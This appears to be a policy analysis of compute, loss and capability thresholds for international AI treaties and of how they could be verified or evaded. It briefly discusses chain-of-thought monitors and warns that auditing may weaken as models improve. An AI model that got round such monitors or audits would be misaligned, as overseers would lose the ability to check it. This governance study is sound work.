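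*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four specify compute cutoffs: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). Some of these also limit the speed of a computing cluster, in FLOP/s.

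| Proposal | Prohibits runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Prohibits clusters above | Licenses or monitors clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No figure | 16 H100 chips (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
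| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The strictest and loosest prohibitions differ by a factor of 1,000. The strictest would have barred DeepSeek from training V3, while the loosest would have allowed a run 300 times as large, and V3 would not have needed a licence under it. The four proposals, none of which comes from a government, are all meant to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, so the gap between governments with different aims could well be wider.

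The speed limits support the limits on total compute by making a violation take longer, which gives the other side more time to notice it. A cluster at Aguirre's maximum speed would need almost four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at Miotti and colleagues' maximum would need more than three years. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the largest cluster that can escape monitoring would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, even if its chips always ran at full speed.

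### The draft by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a treaty text, with rules that depend on the size of a training run. A developer could carry out a run below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would have to report it to a joint technical body, with an estimate of the FLOP and supervised access to all the training code and data.

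American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. The body could also exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology from the ban above 10²⁴.

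In the monitored tier, a developer could no longer prove how much compute it used without revealing how it trains, which is one of the main attractions of using compute as the measure. The tier also starts at 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s, costing about $500,000 in 2025, can perform in roughly a week, so inspectors from both countries would have to visit fairly modest laboratories. That low boundary makes sense if the aim is to catch new training methods early, as Scher and colleagues intend. If two governments only want warning of each other's largest runs, inspecting these smaller laboratories would be very intrusive and provide little extra information.

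A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of them, so nobody can stop people from using them, but the drafters hope to stop anyone from improving them much. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the limit would be about 3% of its original pretraining compute.

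As drafted, however, the limits apply to each run separately, and the articles that set them have no rule for adding up successive runs. A developer could take an old model and train it further in a hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP, none of which it would have to report. Together the runs would use almost 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly ten times the post-training limit. Inspectors might still notice the runs if the developer used a monitored data centre, but the series would not clearly violate the text.

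### Limiting electric power instead

States could also limit the electric power of AI data centres. Power is a coarser measure but easier to observe, and an inspector could check it without knowing anything about the model. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can usually find facilities of that size by their cooling equipment, at least if nobody is hiding them.

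But a power limit restricts only the speed of training, so a developer could reach the same total compute by training for longer. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, almost 40 times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3. A power meter also cannot show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so a limit low enough to prevent large training runs would also shut down much ordinary business. And each generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt, so the same power limit would allow more training every few years.

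### What the total should include

A limit on total compute needs rules about which operations to count. The European Commission has published unusually detailed rules, under which developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The table compares these rules with a draft for an agreement between rival states, which have more reason to exploit each exception.

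| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | Draft rule between states |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Include it, but leave out the training of reward models | Include all of it, with the training of any model that grades the main one |
| Synthetic data | Include the generation of private data, even of discarded samples; leave out public data | The same, but exempt public data only if an unconnected party produced it |
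| Distillation from a larger model | Leave out the training of the larger model | Include the larger model's work in producing training material, and report any model that learned from one above the cutoff |
| A run split into parts | Add the parts together if the developer combines or reuses their parameters | Add every run whose parameters went into the model, whoever carried it out and wherever |
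| Continued training of an old model | Add it to the model's running total | For a reporting duty, do the same; for a prohibition, give each old model one allowance that all later runs share |
| Use of the finished model | Leave it out unless it produces training data | The same, with a separate limit on cluster speed if states want to restrict use |

Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out of the count, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining and developers repeat it many times. That advice is now outdated, because reinforcement learning requires the model to produce many attempts at each problem and so takes far more compute than older kinds of fine-tuning. If a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP covered only pretraining, a developer could use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and the same amount again on reinforcement learning, and still comply. California's law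 avoids this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produces for training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the compute needed to train on it. Suppose a developer uses a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion. This takes about 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 22% of the compute used to pretrain V3. If the rule counted only the tokens the developer kept, the figure would be about 2%, so the Commission counts the discarded ones too. But its exception for public data would let a developer exclude all of this compute by posting the data online before using it, so the draft's exception is narrower.

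It is harder to write a rule for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" and can gain much of its ability with a small fraction of the compute. If the rule ignored the teacher, a state could train one very large model before a limit took effect and then use it to produce a series of strong models that appeared to use little compute. Adding the teacher's full compute to the student's would make a model small enough for a phone count as one of the largest in the world, and the two governments would get more false alarms than they could handle.

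A more practical rule would require a report whenever the teacher model is above the cutoff, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. Even this rule fails when a company trains its model on answers bought from a foreign competitor's chatbot, because the company may not know how much compute the competitor used.

The rule on split runs counts all the compute used to train a model's parameters, even if they were trained in separate runs. Without it, a developer could train ten specialised models with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each, all legal under Scher and colleagues' limit, and merge them into one that took 9 × 10²⁴. A developer could also keep the ten models separate and have them work as a team. No rule that counts compute by model can cover that case, so negotiators would have to decide whether a tightly connected team counts as one system.

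How a rule should treat old models depends on what it does when a model crosses the cutoff. If it only requires a report, counting all compute back to the first day of pretraining does little harm. Under a prohibition, the same method would outlaw even a trivial correction to any old model already over the limit. Scher and colleagues solve this with their separate allowance of 10²³ FLOP, and the draft rule in the table makes all later runs share that allowance, so a developer can't use a new one for each run.

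A limit on training compute does not count the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions, no matter how long it reasons or how many copies run. A government that fears what a rival's existing model could do at scale would have to limit computing clusters, as both Aguirre and Miotti et al. propose.

The Commission also leaves out safety tests, which is sensible because counting them would give developers a reason to test less. It exempts research runs if their only contribution is what people learned from them. This exemption would be dangerous between rivals, because outsiders can't tell a failed experiment that used 10²⁴ FLOP from a successful training run. States could agree to report research runs above a certain size, even if those runs don't count toward a model's total.

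Finally, the text has to define an operation. The old American export formula went wrong partly in how it treated arithmetic on short numbers, and AI developers keep moving to shorter ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. Scher and colleagues convert operations to their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic but use the plain count if it is higher. Under either rule, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers does not lower a developer's count, although its chips may run about twice as fast.

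### How far compute works as a first filter

Even with careful counting rules, compute measures danger only indirectly. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to improve its abilities, and greater abilities tend to raise the risk. These relationships are imprecise, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They want regulators to use it only as a first filter. Models above the cutoff would go through tests and risk assessments, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs.

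Heim and Koessler compare a compute limit to the practice of American environmental officials, who study a site in detail only if a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration. Testing every AI model for dangerous abilities would be slow and expensive, and most of the effort would go to models that could not plausibly have them. The number of users, another possible filter, is known only after release.

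Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, challenged this use of compute in a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind. Google is one of the companies that compute rules affect most, but the objections rest largely on published results. One objection is that some operations improve a model much more than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 95% on difficult mathematics problems. GPT-4o, which Epoch AI thinks is probably the model OpenAI built o1 from, scored 48% and 50%. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference.

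The article also lists compute that existing rules miss. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as all of its pretraining. Better rules can count some of this compute, but they only add up operations. They cannot measure how much each kind of operation contributes to the model's abilities, and Epoch AI argues that nobody understands this well enough to assign weights.

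Epoch AI's remaining objection is that the training total stays the same however much a model gains from the tools its users give it. No counting rule can fix this, and the gap is serious for a state that wants to know what its rival can do now.

Epoch AI nevertheless accepts much of the case for using compute as a filter. It agrees that developers allocate compute before training, that auditors can check it afterwards, and that it can be compared across organisations. It also expected the most advanced abilities to keep appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. Its main disagreement with Heim and Koessler is about how long the filter will keep catching the right models as training methods change. Epoch AI has the better evidence here, since reinforcement learning has already undermined Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute. Heim and Koessler expected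 compute to become gradually less useful as a filter, and wanted regulators to add other measures as that happened.

The filter is also weaker between states. A domestic regulator that sees a large run can order the company to test the model and hand over the results, so a crude compute threshold does limited damage. Two rival states might agree on the threshold but not on the tests. Each large run would then cause alarm that neither state could resolve by investigating, and a dangerous model trained below the threshold would not trigger a warning.

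Secrecy is also a bigger problem between states. Transformer argued that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to their own government about it. But a government that wants to hide a training run from a rival can order the company to keep quiet, and can pay for the data centre itself.

The consequences of crossing a cutoff should therefore affect where states set it. Heim and Koessler advise that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with a higher cutoff, so that a crude measure does not place heavy burdens on harmless models. Scher and colleagues instead attach a complete prohibition to the lowest of the four proposed limits, because they think missing a single dangerous model could be fatal. Governments that do not share this view would find it easier to start with a duty to report runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, since a false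 alarm would then lead only to a phone call and some paperwork.

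## How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

A compute limit becomes less restrictive over time even if everyone obeys it, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation through better network designs, data and training settings. A developer that trains one model a year, each with just under 10²⁵ FLOP, can therefore expect each model to be stronger than the last.

Effective compute expresses this gain in FLOP. It multiplies the compute a developer used by the growth in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date:

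effective compute = C × gᵗ

Effective compute is C × gᵗ, where C is the training compute, t is the number of years since the reference date, and g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If g is 6, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP two years after the reference date counts as 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because a developer using the methods available at the reference date would have needed that much to train an equally capable model.

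### Estimating the yearly gain

Measuring g directly would require training a model with old methods at today's scale and comparing it with a current one. Few people would pay for that, so researchers usually infer g from models that companies have already released.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, inferred it from test results. Any single benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate strong models, so they combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50% on it, and its expected result rises along an S-shaped curve as the gap grows. They then related capability to training compute:

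capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The number k describes how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b describes the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share data and methods but differ in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

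e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The first two Llama families give yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, while the third gives twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

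An earlier study led by Ho, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated the gain at about threefold a year. It used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, so it missed reinforcement learning and other post-training, which have since become much more important. Its estimate is still useful as a cautious lower figure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the wider evidence and found that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. It also found that all the estimates rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions.

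Measuring how quickly other developers catch up gives much higher figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute where Scher and colleagues work, tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of capability levels between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and the weighted average was about sixtyfold. As a check, the article compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the compute and did better on tests.

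The catch-up figures are noisy, with rates for individual capability levels ranging from twofold to almost 30,000-fold. The article's overall estimate was twentyfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. A critic commenting on the article's LessWrong version added that developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, and that newer models often reason for longer when they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

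### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and the savings hardly changed with the size of the run.

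The transformer is the network design behind almost all current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the much larger compute budgets of 2023 and found a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the switch to transformers and a 2022 correction to how developers split compute between model size and training data. At small scale, the researchers could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. The earlier study led by Ho had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period without distinguishing between large and small runs.

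If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a hidden project with a few hundred chips gains much less from new methods than the usual estimates of g imply. A strict compute limit would also slow algorithmic progress, because developers could not reach the scale at which some methods become useful and might never learn which methods those are. The limit would still weaken, but more slowly than past rates of progress suggest.

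There are good reasons not to rely on this result. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 uses over a thousand times as many for each token. The extrapolation is also sensitive to small changes in the fitted curves: the ICML conference abstract gives the total gain as 6,930-fold, twice the other figure. The study ends in 2023, before developers applied reinforcement learning on a large scale.

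Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also argues that the effect is small when companies measure progress year to year. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company's efficiency seems to have grown a little more than threefold. If it had used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, matching the result with the 2025 methods would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain.

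Davidson wants to know whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips, and a treaty that freezes training compute raises the same question. The dispute is over whether the benefits of scale build up over a decade of growing budgets or matter within a year or two. Only AI companies have the data to settle it, and Davidson asks them to publish it. Until they do, negotiators would be unwise to assume that a compute limit will slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it.

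### How quickly a fixed cutoff decays

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed compute limit allows ten times as much effective compute after ln 10 ÷ ln g years. This takes 1.3 years if efficiency grows sixfold a year and 2.1 years if it grows threefold.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a cutoff of 10²⁶ FLOP. To catch models of the same capability in December 2026, about 3.1 years later, a government would have to divide that cutoff by g^3.1, where g is the yearly factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

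| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Years until a fixed cutoff admits ten times the effective compute | Cutoff in December 2026 equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Earlier study, pretraining only | 2.1 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 1.3 | 4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | 1.0 | 1 × 10²³ FLOP |
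| 20-fold | MIRI, developers catching up | 0.8 | 9 × 10²¹ FLOP |

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the equivalent cutoff would be slightly below the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. At sixfold, it would be about an eighth of that compute. At twentyfold, it would fall under 10²² FLOP, the level below which Scher and colleagues' draft requires no report.

The calculation assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate that is the same for training runs of every size. If part of the gain appears only at large scale, a run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP would produce a weaker model than the one it is supposed to match, and the equivalent cutoff would be higher. The model to be matched is also hypothetical, because no known model had used 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed the order. A smaller model that matches a larger one on benchmarks may still store fewer facts or perform worse on unfamiliar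 problems. The figures in the table are therefore better for judging how often states would need to revise a cutoff than for choosing its exact value.

In December 2026, Anthropic released evidence that better algorithms are already weakening the compute limits in current law. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They included some that set new performance records, and Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Those models fall below California's cutoff, which the state adopted to catch the most advanced models.

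Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said publicly that day that a cutoff of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower cutoff to affect it more than most.

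Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so it does not establish how much compute Anthropic's strongest ones took. Anthropic's methods are also unusually good. A less efficient developer might still need more than 10²⁶ FLOP to build a comparable model, so the same cutoff could catch the weaker of two rival developers and miss the stronger.

### Leaders and followers

Better algorithms let leading developers build new, more capable systems with the compute they already have, and let followers reproduce last year's abilities with far fewer chips. Followers usually gain faster because they can train on the leaders' outputs, copy published methods and avoid approaches that have already failed.

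For two rivals at the frontier, the more immediate problem is that better algorithms let leaders build more capable models with the same compute. Each could obey the compute limit and still build models that approach the abilities the other fears. Better algorithms also let followers catch up with fewer chips, which does more damage to verification because a developer that needs fewer chips is easier to hide.

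How much easier this becomes depends on g, the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. Scher and colleagues' draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100 chips from monitoring. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year since October 2023, a 16-chip cluster running at full speed could match a 10²⁶ FLOP run from that month in about nine months. With threefold growth, it would need more than six years. Both would take longer in practice because chips never run at full speed and small clusters may miss efficiency gains that depend on scale.

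In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong called Kaplan's disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that this year's new methods are about three times as efficient. In that case, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it.

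Nesov's numbers are guesses, but the reply is sound within limits. Inspectors would still have a fair chance of finding a facility large enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, so compute monitoring can still give warning of the newest abilities. Monitoring becomes less useful for each ability the longer that ability has existed, so an agreement might delay a covert project by a few years without preventing it.

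### Overhang

States could keep lowering the limit to compensate for better algorithms, but that would create a different danger called overhang. This is progress that goes unused because of the limit, which a state could apply quickly if the limit ended or the state decided to cheat.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains that companies that agree to cap what their models can do still have a reason to look for better methods, so they accumulate improvements they are not allowed to use. Someone may leak or steal these improvements. A company that breaks the limit, or any company once the limit ends, can use them to catch up very quickly with where it would have been without the limit.

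A falling compute cutoff would also let unused capacity build up. Suppose two states divide their cutoff by six each year to match the growth in efficiency. After two years, each is limited to a thirty-sixth of the original compute but can use it 36 times as efficiently. A state that breaks the agreement and returns to the original cutoff gains a factor of 36 in effective compute in a single training run. A fixed cutoff leaves less capacity unused, because developers apply new methods as they find them. But unused capacity can still build up in hardware if a state keeps adding chips to serve customers, since it could switch them to training.

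Larsen and colleagues think a delay is usually still worthwhile, unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. They note that governments could lift a limit gradually. Their argument works better for companies, which can use the extra time to make their systems safer, than for hostile states. A state that fears a sudden jump by its rival has more reason to attack at the first sign of cheating, and a large overhang leaves it less time to check whether the sign was real.

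### Keeping a limit up to date

States could agree in advance to lower the cutoff each year. Export officials raised their limits on computer speed, but a limit meant to track danger has to fall as each operation becomes more useful. Anthropic's move from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ is a modest example. It lowered the cutoff tenfold, while efficiency would have grown about seventeenfold between October 2023 and June 2026 even at the threefold rate.

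A falling cutoff would require states to reveal little more than a fixed one does, since developers would still declare only the compute they used. States would find it harder to agree on how fast the cutoff should fall. If they assume that efficiency triples each year when it actually grows sixfold, the cutoff will be twice as lenient as they intended after one year and eight times as lenient after three. The best evidence of the true rate is in companies' private records. A state whose laboratories had secretly found much better methods would gladly accept the slower rate estimated from public models.

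Lower cutoffs also bring in more laboratories. If the limit fell sixfold a year, it would drop from 10²⁵ FLOP to below 10²³ in less than three years, and inspectors would be visiting university departments. Epoch AI adds that regular updates could be enough if only pretraining methods were improving, but that new kinds of training change the relationship between compute and ability in ways that can't be predicted when setting a schedule. Because the agreed rate may well be wrong, a falling cutoff is better for deciding which training runs must be reported than which are banned.

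States could try to slow algorithmic progress by limiting research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Larsen and colleagues would also favour a capability cap much more if it came with measures to stop unused improvements from piling up. Limits on research would address both the decay and the overhang, but they are by far the most intrusive option. To check compliance, inspectors would have to read code and experiment records and learn what researchers are working on, and this information would help a rival catch up.

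Even an independent evaluator in a company's own country can have trouble publishing this kind of evidence. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, extensive access to internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The same concern would apply to Chinese inspectors at an American laboratory, or American inspectors at a Chinese one, because they would work for the government of those other developers.

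States could limit the computing power spent on research experiments rather than try to limit the spread of ideas. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes reporting how it divides its compute and what share of its AI research AI systems carry out. A rival who saw those figures would learn the company's priorities but not its methods. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some improvements show up only in large experiments, a cap on experimental compute would delay many of the most valuable ones. It would do little to slow improvements that a few people can find through reasoning and experiments on a small cluster.

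Another approach is to make new methods public. Under the Plan A proposal, which backslashN describes, developers would share their algorithmic advances, and inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. Neither side could then build a secret lead in algorithms. But publication would also give the advances to everyone else, including covert projects, so the plan depends on finding their clusters before better algorithms make dangerous work possible on clusters too small to find.

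In principle, states could set the limit in effective compute, a unit that accounts for gains in algorithmic efficiency. They would choose a reference training method, such as the published code and data for an open model, and use it to train models of several sizes to learn how performance improves with compute. They would then work out how much compute the reference method would have needed to match each new model. In Davidson's example, the 2026 run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count as 10²⁶ FLOP, measured against the methods of 2025.

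The measured gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of modern models, each trained with more compute than the last, seems to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. Negotiators could therefore decide whether a future model breaks the limit by choosing an older or newer reference, and each side would prefer the one that favours its own laboratories.

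Developers would also have to reveal either their training methods, so that inspectors could repeat them at a smaller scale, or the performance of the finished model. Smaller training runs would miss the gains that appear only at large scale. Measuring performance would keep the methods secret, but states could no longer apply the limit before a training run begins. If states have to measure a model's performance anyway, setting the limit on performance would be simpler.

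## Limiting pretraining loss or a combined capability score

A limit on performance could be based on how well the pretrained model predicts text, or on a single score that combines the finished model's results on many tests. OpenAI argued for the first kind of limit in November 2026, and less than two weeks later Anthropic explained why it would not be enough. Both were writing for other AI companies, and neither proposed a treaty.

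### How loss registers better methods

To find a model's pretraining loss, testers take the base model, meaning the model as it stands after pretraining, and give it text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The testers look up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like", take its natural logarithm and reverse the sign. They do the same for every token and average the results:

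loss = −(1 ÷ n) × sum of ln(probability of each correct token)

Here n is the number of tokens, and the loss is measured in nats. If the model assigns each correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 nats, and if it assigns one tenth, the loss is 2.30. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, and a loss of 0.7 to about 2.

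Loss depends on data and methods as well as compute. If a laboratory found a way to train the same model with half the compute, a compute limit would let it use the saving to train a better model. A loss limit would require it to stop at the same loss as before, which it would now reach with half the compute. States would therefore not need to keep tightening a loss limit as pretraining methods improve.

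Loss is also a fairly early signal, and Kaplan notes that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. An inspector could ask for a pause as a training run approached the loss limit, before post-training turned the base model into a useful system.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that a model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. If so, progress in prediction, as measured by loss, is the best single guide to when new abilities will appear. He also published OpenAI's loss figures back to GPT-3.5, accepting that they would show competitors where the company stood.

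OpenAI has proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). To pass the first limit, developers would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow.

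Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, without knowing what they will be, and expects current methods of auditing models to work less well by then. But Pachocki did not propose that range as the limit, and several OpenAI employees stressed that the company was not making a specific proposal. The condition for passing a limit may be harder to define than the limit itself. OpenAI named no one to judge whether a developer had met it, and Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubted that anyone could soon produce strong evidence that it was safe to resume.

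Larsen and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, list four difficulties that Pachocki concedes. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to test results that anyone could act on, they leave out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

A government cannot tell from a loss of 0.7 whether a model can break into a power company's network. Loss is an average over all the text, including brackets and common words that every good model predicts easily. Bradley, Biderman, Koyejo and colleagues (2024) studied why particular skills are hard to forecast, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that each step in turning a model's probabilities into a test score weakened the statistical link with the model's scale. For instance, a model may give the right answer a steadily higher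 probability, but its score changes only when that answer becomes more probable than any of the wrong ones.

A given fall in loss is hard to interpret because the lowest possible loss is unknown. Some text, such as a random password in a computer program, is unpredictable even to a perfect model. If the lowest possible loss on a test is 0.5, a model that goes from 0.9 to 0.7 has eliminated half of its avoidable error, but if the lowest possible loss is 0.65, it has eliminated four fifths.

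### Converting losses to a common unit

Companies use different tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens, and this can make the worse model look better. GPT-3's vocabulary had about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4's about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict because each contains more text, but the model has fewer to predict. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its losses per token look lower and a shared limit on loss per token would stop its models sooner.

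Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte.

bits per byte = loss in nats per token ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

The constant 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts nats to bits. In an invented example, laboratory A reports a loss of 0.9 and its tokens average 4 bytes, while laboratory B reports 0.7 with tokens of 3 bytes:

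- A: 0.9 ÷ (0.693 × 4) = 0.325 bits per byte
- B: 0.7 ÷ (0.693 × 3) = 0.337 bits per byte

B reports the lower loss, but A's model compresses text slightly better. A limit of 0.8 nats per token would have stopped B but not A.

OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim's criticism by saying that the adjustment is not difficult, and they are right about the arithmetic. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* made losses comparable across tokenizers for 19 models with published parameters. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set for all the leading companies.

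However, a common unit is of little use unless the models are tested on the same text. In the usual encoding, a Chinese character takes three bytes and carries far more meaning than an English letter, so bits per byte on Chinese text cannot be compared with bits per byte on English text. A model trained mostly on one language will also predict that language better. American and Chinese negotiators would have to agree on how much English, Chinese and computer code the test contained.

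### The sharp fall in loss since early 2026

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would take nine years at the earlier rate and about fifteen months at the later one.

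The steeper line covers less than a year of models from one company. Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help interpret it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

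Using code as the test text raised another doubt, because recent models train on more code. Ivanov tested open models on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and got much the same results from each. This makes the use of code less worrying, but there could still be a problem with OpenAI's particular sample.

Even if the fall in loss is real, it may only reflect OpenAI catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a large stock of chips within a few months. This fits Mowshowitz's finding that loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. But the argument relies partly on outsiders' guesses about OpenAI's training schedule. A foreign intelligence service would have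 the same trouble distinguishing a burst of catching up from a lasting acceleration, which would alarm it far more.

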